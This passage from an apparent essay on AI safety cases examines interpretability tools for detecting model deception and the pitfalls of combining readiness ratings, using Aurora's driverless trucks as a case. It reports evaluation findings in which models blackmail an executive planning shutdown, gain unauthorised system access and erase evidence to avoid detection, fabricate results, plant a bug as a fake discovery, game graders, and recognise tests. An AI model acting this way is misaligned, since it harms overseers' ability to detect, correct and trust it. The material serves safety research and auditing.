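AuditBench shows that internal tools can help an auditor detect a problem in some models. On one easy model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the flaw in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, although two black-box tools got it to 15. The benchmark offers little support for P2, because every model in it has a hidden flaw, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. Several of the behaviours, such as flattery, also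 don't require deceptive reasoning. Sheshadri and colleagues add that nobody knows which of their training methods best matches how a flaw would arise in a future frontier model.

### Descriptions that can be false

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in English. One model writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

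A description can be good enough for this and still contain false claims. In a test on 40 conversations reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor model picked the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of different activations. When the alternative was a fluent description containing one, two or four false claims, the monitor picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a serious weakness for P2, because "the model plans to report the error" and "the model plans to hide the error" differ by one claim.

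In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built several tests with known answers for NLAs that read a small open model, Qwen3-8B. In the test closest to P2, they gave the model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some NLA descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as invented. But scores varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

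In another test, the model answered 30 questions with the correct option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA description and decided whether the mark had caused the mistake. The researchers could check the judge's decision because they had also asked the question without the misleading mark. Scores stopped improving early in training, and better versions of the method didn't raise them. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work in which several interpretability tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues think identifying strategic deception depends on this kind of prediction.

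NLAs revealed some things that Qwen3-8B couldn't report on its own. The model identified a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the writer's essay. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the essay alone. A developer should therefore compare any interpretability tool with a strong model that reads the same transcript.

### Gurnee and colleagues on the Jacobian lens

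In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens that the activation disposes the model to produce, now or later. The calculation is

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)),

where *h* is the activation, *J* is the average effect of a small change in *h* on the model's final layer, and *W* converts the final layer into a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers estimate *J* once for each layer of a model, from a thousand prompts, so the lens is cheap to use.

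The researchers used the lens to examine a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13.

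Here interpretability helps show how far to trust another test's result. A developer who relied on the original result of zero would have been relying partly on the model recognising the test. The finding counts only modestly against a claim such as "red teaming does not elicit subversion", because the model still declined to blackmail anyone in 167 runs, and removing part of its internal state might have disturbed its judgement in other ways.

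Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models with implanted flaws. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. As this model began to answer 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "secretly", which it hardly ever listed for an unflawed version. The other model had learned to exploit biases in the software that scored its answers. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, and listed neither word for the comparison model.

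These results are encouraging for P2, but they come from two flaws, and the researchers chose which words to count knowing what each flaw was, which someone auditing a new model wouldn't know. The lens also found no sign of the first flaw on prompts unrelated to coding.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that reading a model this way is enough to monitor it. They found that models do some routine computations without using the representations that the lens reads, and well-practised harmful behaviour might not use them either. The lens might also miss a plan that involves a concept no single token names.

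The J-lens and NLAs partly agree about when a model recognises a test. An NLA-based system flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness of being tested. A score based on the J-lens ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one 85% of the time. Both measures also fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), such checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. That helps with P1, because testers need to know when a model recognises a test, but it doesn't show that either tool would detect deception.

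### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic already uses these tools to audit models before release. Bazzani and Mossing describe two cases. In the first, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.8, while still in training, was sometimes reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output had mentioned. In the second, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. According to the NLA descriptions, it removed the evidence to avoid detection.

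Gurnee and colleagues add a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception. They also applied the lens to a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model ignored fabricated search results without saying why. The lens listed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model took the results for an attack.

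Researchers used interpretability to detect or explain a problem in all four cases. The behavior of the Mythos and Opus 4.6 models had already revealed the problems, and the tools added evidence about why the models behaved that way. The discovery of Opus 4.8's reasoning about a grader is more valuable because the transcript didn't reveal it, but that also makes it harder to confirm. A safety case could cite any of these as a problem that the developer found and investigated, but none of them shows how many similar problems the tools missed.

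### An illustrative ladder for P2

Like the ladder for P1, this ladder is illustrative, and nobody has tested whether its levels predict anything. Each level requires meeting all the levels below it. A rating of P2 covers one tool, one version of a model and one kind of deception, and it no longer applies once the model changes.

| Level | Pass condition | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated | Before testing, researchers record what the tool should flag, what counts as a flag, and how many misses and false alarms the safety case can tolerate | Reading a match into vague output afterwards |
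| 2. Internal | The tool finds deception that a strong model misses when it reads only the transcript | Mistaking a guess from the text for a reading of the model's state |
| 3. Blind | Auditors examine a mixture of deceptive and sound models without knowing which is which, and stay within both limits | Trusting a tool that works only for people who know the answer |
| 4. Varied | The tool stays within both limits when other people implant the deception by unfamiliar methods and train the model to hide it | Detecting the traces of one training method |
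| 5. Natural | The tool stays within both limits on confirmed cases of deception that nobody implanted | Assuming that implanted and natural deception look alike inside a model |
| 6. Unavoidable | Researchers can show that this kind of deception has to pass through what the tool reads, even if the model has learned to evade the tool | Missing deception that leaves no trace the tool can read |

The probes in AISI's game failed at level 3. The J-lens results suggest that the lens might pass level 2, but someone would first have to set limits on misses and false alarms and compare the lens with a strong reader of the same transcripts.

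With more work, a tool could pass levels 3 and 4. Researchers could add non-deceptive models to a benchmark like AuditBench and train enough deceptive ones to measure a miss rate.

P2 stalls at level 5 because researchers can't produce cases of natural strategic deception on demand. They would need at least 59 confirmed cases to show a miss rate below 5%. Even if they found that many, most would be cases that a model had failed to hide, where an internal tool is least necessary.

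The order of the top two levels is debatable, because a convincing argument at level 6 would make natural cases less important. But to make that argument, researchers would have to rule out every way a model could deceive without using the representations the tool reads, including ways nobody has thought of.

A developer can reach a higher level by narrowing the premise. Models already fabricate results without being trained to, and a researcher can confirm a fabrication by checking whether a reported bug or citation exists. A tool for flagging silent fabrication could therefore reach level 5. The safety case could then rely on the tool to catch fabricated results, but not to catch a plan to undermine the developer's controls.

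### Counting features

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei writes that researchers at Anthropic, the company he runs, found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The ratio of the two figures, about 3%, is a poor measure of progress because the billion is a guess and a count of features doesn't show which ones are missing. Researchers could find another 30 million without finding one that helps them recognise deception. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any group of models.

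The usual score for NLAs, which measures how well the second model rebuilds the activation, is no better a measure of P2. Bazzani and Mossing found that the score kept improving with further training while the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how a model had solved a maths problem. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), this score is still the main criterion users apply.

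Both numbers describe how developed a method is, so they belong in a report on the method's maturity. Either could be added to the P2 ladder if researchers showed that tools with better numbers miss less deception. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* calls standard metrics for interpretability "potentially premature" and says ranking developers' efforts is currently difficult.

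### Amodei's target and Nanda's doubts

In the same 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI. He was encouraged by an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that colleagues had implanted in a model. The goal was more ambitious than his forecast that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years.

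Since then, researchers have built tools that describe a model's state in words, and Anthropic has used them on models it was about to release. But detection rates in published tests are still well short of reliable. Even on AuditBench's easiest models, the agent with internal tools failed more than half the time. AuditBench did not include NLAs or the J-lens, so the newest tools might do better, and Anthropic may have unpublished results.

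Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote the paper on deception detectors with Smith and Chughtai, once believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now doubts either interpretability or black-box testing will provide them for AI far more capable than people, unless there is a major breakthrough. Interpretability tools miss things, researchers can't measure how much they miss, and proving that a model contains no deception seems extremely hard. He still supports the research because an imperfect tool is useful if it makes different mistakes from the other safeguards.

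A developer who uses a probe alongside a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning should report how many of the monitor's misses the probe catches, as well as the probe's overall success rate. Suppose the monitor catches 80 of 100 deceptive runs and the probe catches 30. If 10 of those 30 are runs the monitor missed, using both cuts the misses from 20 to 10, but if the monitor already caught all 30, the probe adds nothing. The probe's overall success rate is 30% in both cases.

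A developer's safety case that uses a probe like this needs only a weaker premise than P2, namely that the probe catches some of the deception that other safeguards miss. Blind tests on implanted flaws could give reasonable support for that premise, but they wouldn't show how much the probe helps against natural deception.

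## Combining many ratings into one figure

A safety case can easily have dozens of premises, each with its own level, and whoever approves the model will want an overall figure. An assessor could report the lowest level, the average, or the share of claims the team has finished with. She could also list every level without combining them.

Suppose two arguments each depend on three premises, which assessors rate on a nine-level scale.

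| Argument | Levels | Average | Average if the top level is numbered 7 | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 9 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 3 |
| B | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4 |

A has the higher average. If the designers of the scale then remove two levels just below the top because nobody uses them, the top level becomes 7 and B has the higher average, although nobody has learned anything new about either argument.

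This happens because the levels form an ordinal scale, which has an order but no fixed distance between levels. Averaging treats a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 8 to 9, and nothing in the definitions supports that. Comparing the lowest levels avoids this problem, since B's worst premise is ahead of A's however someone numbers the scale. Renumbering doesn't affect comparisons of the median (the middle level) either, but the median doesn't reflect how weak the worst premise is, so levels of 5, 5 and 1 have the same median as 5, 5 and 4.

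Averages would mislead even if the levels were evenly spaced, because a high rating for one premise can hide a low rating for another that the conclusion needs. Averaged confidence figures have the same problem.

### System readiness levels

In the survey by Tomaschek and colleagues, practitioners ranked the lack of an overall figure among the four most critical problems with technology readiness levels (TRLs). Brian Sauser and colleagues had already proposed one in 2006, called a "system readiness level". They rate each component's TRL and the maturity of each connection between components, then combine the two sets of ratings by multiplying and averaging.

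For a system of two connected components, with every rating divided by 9 so that it can't exceed 1, and with each component counted as fully integrated with itself, the formula simplifies to

SRL = (*T*₁ + *T*₂)(1 + *I*) / 4,

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the ratings of the components and *I* is the rating of the connection. Only the sum of the component ratings matters. A system with components at TRL 9 and TRL 3 therefore gets the same score as one with both components at TRL 6. If the connection is at level 6, both systems score 0.56, although half of the first system has never got past a basic laboratory experiment.

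In a 2013 critique of system readiness levels, Edouard Kujawski objected that multiplying and averaging are not meaningful operations on ordinal ratings, so the result has no definite meaning. Ordinary TRLs leave out the connections between components. Rating those connections, as system readiness levels require, makes managers look at them, but managers can do this without the formula.

### Where the lowest level misleads

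The lowest-level rule suits an argument that fails if any one premise fails, but it's too strict when premises back each other up. Suppose a developer has two separate reasons to think its model won't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. First, tests found no dangerous ability. This reason relies on P1, the premise that the tests would have shown such an ability. Second, safeguards would stop an attacker even if the model had the ability, and nobody can copy the model and remove the safeguards. The developer might report the following.

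| Premise | Level needed | Level now | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests would have shown the ability (P1) | 5 | 3 | Down from 5 in May, after a new tool raised similar models' scores |
| The safeguards would stop attackers | 4 | 4 | Up from 3 in March |
| Nobody can copy the model | 4 | 5 | None this year |

Only the first reason has failed, and the second is enough by itself, so rating the whole argument at its lowest level, 3, would wrongly suggest that it has failed. The sensible rule is to rate each line of argument by its weakest premise, then use the rating of the strongest line.

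That rule works only if the lines are separate. If the model is hiding its abilities, it will hold back both when testers measure those abilities and when they check the safeguards by trying to get harmful help, so they will overrate the safeguards as well. The developer should then treat the two lines as sharing a premise, and the level of that premise limits the level of both.

Rating an argument by its lowest-rated premise can also be too generous. An argument with twenty premises at level 5 gets the same rating as an argument with two, even though small doubts about separate premises add up. The rule also makes no sense across scales that define their levels differently. Level 4 for P1 can't be ranked against level 4 for P2 (the premise that a tool reading the model's internal states would flag deceptive reasoning), because the first concerns how hard the testers tried and the second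 concerns unfamiliar ways of implanting deception.

A table like the one above avoids this problem because it compares each premise's level only with the level the safety case needs. But the table gets long, and a busy reader with sixty rows will combine the ratings into her own total. The developer can help by putting the premises that fall short at the top, along with what depends on them.

### Aurora's self-driving trucks

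The fullest public record of a company measuring its progress towards a finished safety case comes from Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks. Aurora decided not to run driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston until it had closed a safety case for that route. Aurora (2022) reported that its driverless safety case had almost 500 claims.

Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how the company closes a claim. A team first defines what would satisfy the claim. Teams from across the company then gather evidence, such as road tests, simulations and hardware designs. Aurora's own safety case leads assess that evidence, ask for more if needed, and close the claim when they are satisfied.

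Aurora reported its progress to shareholders as an Autonomy Readiness Measure, "a weighted measure of completeness across all claims". It published the first value in its *First Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023), and its *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024) charts the first four values. The table adds three later values and shows how fast the measure rose.

| Date | Measure | Points gained per month | Planned launch |
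|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | 44% | – | End of 2024 |
| 30 June 2023 | 65% | 7.0 | End of 2024 |
| 30 September 2023 | 84% | 6.3 | End of 2024 |
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% | 2.6 | End of 2024 |
| Mid-April 2024 | 95% | 0.7 | End of 2024 |
| End of October 2024 | 97% | 0.3 | April 2025 |
| End of January 2025 | 99% | 0.7 | April 2025 |

An investor who extended the trend in September 2023 would have expected 100% by the middle of December. Aurora's driverless trucks began hauling freight at the end of April 2025, more than sixteen months later.

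Aurora did not make this mistake. Throughout 2023 it planned to launch at the end of 2024, and it missed that date by about four months, which is a good result for a new technology. But its managers must have based the plan on which claims were left, because the percentage would have given a much earlier date.

Aurora had less success with an intermediate milestone, "Aurora Driver Ready", the point at which it would be confident in its self-driving system without a person on board. It first planned to get there by the end of 2023, but moved the date to around the end of March 2024 in its *Third Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023). By May, in its *First Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024), it was counting the milestone as part of the launch.

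### What the last few per cent contained

Aurora's *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) lists the main work that remained at 97%. The company still had to refine and validate some driving on surface streets, which it had scheduled late in its plan, and some rarer kinds of roadworks. It also had to close a small number of claims about the truck's redundant systems.

Redundant systems on these trucks, including backup braking, steering and power, matter most when nobody is in the cab to take over. A truck with open claims about them could therefore be unfit to drive alone even if the measure stood at 97%. When teams put off difficult claims, or claims that depend on another company's work, the last few per cent are usually among the slowest to complete and the most important.

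The total was also a poor guide to the kind of work left. According to the *AUR Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2024), Aurora had originally estimated that its self-driving system would be ready at about 95%, and that the remaining 5% or so would be claims about the vehicle. The measure reached 95% in April 2024, but six months later, at 97%, Aurora was still validating driving behaviour. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) attributes the rise to 99% to closing software claims. Some vehicle claims had presumably closed before the software claims, which a single percentage can't show.

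In November 2023, Aurora had given its shareholders a breakdown alongside the 84%. It reported that it had closed all the hardware and support-service claims it needed for launch, that three vehicle claims were waiting for tests on a truck its partners were still developing, and that a few software claims would take longer than planned. The breakdown was more useful than the percentage because a reader could work out from it what was holding up the launch and who had to fix it.

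The letters attribute about 95% of the measure to the self-driving system but don't list the other weights, which could make a large difference. With 500 equally weighted claims, each would count for 0.2%. If the three vehicle claims made up all of the remaining 5%, each would count for about 1.7%, or about eight times as much. An outsider can't tell whether the last 3% in October 2024 was fifteen ordinary claims or two heavily weighted ones.

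In 2023, Aurora also described the measure as the share of work completed between having every driving capability in place and being Aurora Driver Ready. By that description, it should have been 0% when every capability was in place, but it was 44%.

### Who checked Aurora's claims

Outsiders examined parts of Aurora's work. In the third quarter of 2024, two driver-training organisations, J. J. Keller and Roadmaster, assessed Aurora's system as they would a human truck driver, and Aurora reported that the system met or exceeded the standard. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* adds that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system and that an external board of experts advises the company.

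None of these reviews checks whether the closed claims should have been closed. A driving assessment covers the situations that come up during it, and an audit of a management system covers how the organisation works. Aurora's own staff judged the evidence for each claim, and its chief executive and other leaders made the final decision to launch.

In May 2025, soon after the launch, the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that the truck didn't need an observer to be safe. A year later, Aurora was preparing a new fleet that would run "without a partner-requested observer" (*First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). PACCAR's request shows that a finished safety case records the judgement of the people who closed it and that a well-informed partner can disagree, though it doesn't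 prove that the safety case was wrong.

Aurora was still right to use the percentage to report progress but require every claim to be closed before launch. An AI developer could do the same, provided its managers never treated "97% closed" as permission to release a model.

### Percentage scores for safety frameworks

AI developers do not publish a measure like Aurora's, but others have given percentage scores to some of the developers' documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the policies in which twelve developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management, and they drew their 65 criteria largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

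Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The researchers weight the criteria within four areas, and each area counts for a quarter of the overall score. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54%.

These percentages have the same weakness as averaged levels. A score of 25% means that a framework addresses a criterion "partially", and 50% means "moderately", but there is no reason why "moderately" should count exactly twice as much as "partially". Suppose one framework gets 25% on two equally weighted criteria, and another gets 50% on the first and 10% on the second. The second framework has the higher average, 30% against 25%. If the researchers had set "moderately" at 35%, the second framework's average would be 22.5%, and the first would rank higher.

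Close rankings also depend on the weights. The table gives four of the twelve developers.

| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% because of its governance score. If governance counted for 15% of the total and the other three areas split the rest equally, OpenAI would lead by 33.0% to 32.3%. Either weighting is defensible, so the one-point difference means very little. Anthropic would rank above Cohere under any weighting, because it scores higher in all four areas.

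xAI and NVIDIA have the same total for quite different reasons. xAI does better at identifying and analysing risks but gets only 5% for treating them, meaning the measures that would keep the risks down. A regulator who looked only at the two totals would not know to ask xAI about its safeguards.

When a developer can reach the same goal in two ways, Stelling and colleagues sometimes use the higher of the two scores. For instance, a developer that does not run thorough evaluations itself can still get full marks if it has a third party run them. This avoids the common error of marking a developer down for lacking one practice when it has an adequate substitute.

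They also acknowledge that their scores measure only what a framework commits the developer to, so a company could describe excellent procedures and ignore them, or set its danger thresholds far too high, and still do well. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in their assessment, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20% because it also considered things like safety research. A developer therefore shouldn't cite a good score in a safety case in place of evidence for a premise such as P1.

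### Roadmaps and live indicators

Stelling and colleagues assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a third version built around two new kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company sets public goals for its safety work and commits to grading its own progress. In a Risk Report, it explains how a model's capabilities and safeguards combine, and judges the remaining risk.

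This division is sensible because a company could meet nine of ten roadmap goals and miss the only one that a particular safety case depends on. The roadmap would then look like a success even though the Risk Report should look much worse. A reader should be able to trace each goal to the premises it supports, as Britain's nuclear regulators asked of the waste agency's research plan.

Both documents describe the situation at the time of writing. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to keep a safety case current. It links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the system marks the claim as in doubt and people review every part of the safety case that relies on it. The idea comes partly from self-driving vehicles, and Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*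 also describes using such indicators for early warning.

For example, a developer might claim that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Each week a red team tries a new set of requests. If the safeguards block only 97%, the claim reopens automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to report the result.

Live indicators help less with P1 and P2, because a missed capability or undetected deception produces no signal. Developers can still monitor for changes that would weaken P1, such as new software that raises the scores of similar models, or a rise in how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

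The fifty indicators on a dashboard also have to be combined, since someone will want to know whether the dashboard is green overall. If it turns green when 95% of the indicators are healthy, it has the same fault as an average. It would be better to base the overall status on the structure of the argument, so that a failed indicator affects the conclusion unless another line of argument can support that conclusion.

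### How ratings get inflated

Aurora published its measure in letters to shareholders, whose money it needed. In the quarter when the measure rose from 65% to 84%, Aurora raised $853 million from investors. There is no sign that Aurora manipulated the figure. Its progress became very slow and it announced a delay, which is roughly what one would expect from honest reporting of a difficult project. But any company that needs investors' money has a reason to prefer a higher figure, and an AI developer whose release depends on a rating has an even stronger reason.

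It is easy to raise a percentage without lying. Suppose a team has closed 450 of 500 equally weighted claims, or 90%.

- It removes 20 difficult open claims from the scope, and the figure rises to 94%.
- It adds 100 easy claims and closes them in an afternoon, for 92%.
- It relaxes the definition of a satisfied claim, which closes another 25 and gives 95%.

Changing the claims can be proper. Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, explain that Aurora drops claims about training human operators from the safety case for trucks without an operator. Narrowing the scope can be proper too. In February 2025, when the measure stood at 99%, Aurora told shareholders that validated driving at night and in rain would come in the second half of the year. Aurora disclosed this limit, but anyone who saw only the 99% figure would probably have assumed that the trucks could already drive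 at night.

Developers can also change their thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have removed the thresholds for other reasons, but outsiders can't tell, because several developers have weakened their commitments without publishing a change log or a justification.

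Funding can distort ratings in a different way. If a laboratory pays its teams for each level they gain, the teams will choose premises that are easy to raise from 2 to 3 and avoid one that has been stuck at 4 for two years.

If a developer publishes the criteria and weights before the work starts, outsiders can spot most of these tricks. Aurora's practice of deciding early what would satisfy each claim is a good model, although a company should also let outsiders see those definitions. When the list of claims changes, the developer can report the percentage under both the old list and the new one. If the figure rises from 90% to 94% under the new list but not under the old one, the developer should explain why.

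Outside assessors help if the developer doesn't choose which evidence they see. They can check a random sample of claims instead of repeating the whole assessment. If a tenth of the closed claims should have stayed open, an assessor who picks 30 closed claims at random has about a 96% chance of including at least one that was wrongly closed. She still has to recognise the mistake, so she needs the evidence rather than a summary.

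Outside assessors can also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped the company G42 write its safety framework, then ranked that framework third of twelve in its assessment. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their individual scores, so readers can check each of G42's scores.

Beuse and Lieu, who wrote their paper for Aurora, warn that legally requiring safety cases might turn them into a "check-the-box exercise" aimed at compliance. A company has an obvious interest in saying this, and a voluntary safety case can also become a box-ticking exercise when a launch date depends on it. But penalties do affect what companies write down. Under California's SB-53, a large AI developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, which gives it a reason to write vague commitments that are hard to violate.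 Scores like SaferAI's create the opposite incentive because they reward firm, detailed commitments.

Downgrades need the most protection, because everyone involved in a project has a reason to avoid them. The developer should publish each one with its date and cause, and keep the old rating visible. It should also treat downgrades as a normal result of testing, since staff who expect to be reprimanded for reopening a claim will stop looking for reasons to do so.

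A series of ratings that never falls deserves some suspicion, and Aurora's published readiness values only rose. In the fourth quarter of 2024, a software problem contributed to a slight fall in the share of truckloads that needed no on-site support, from 80% to 79%, while the readiness measure rose from 97% towards 99%. The two figures may be consistent, because Aurora counts on-site support even when it is unrelated to safety. An outsider could tell only from a record of which claims the company re-examined after the problem.
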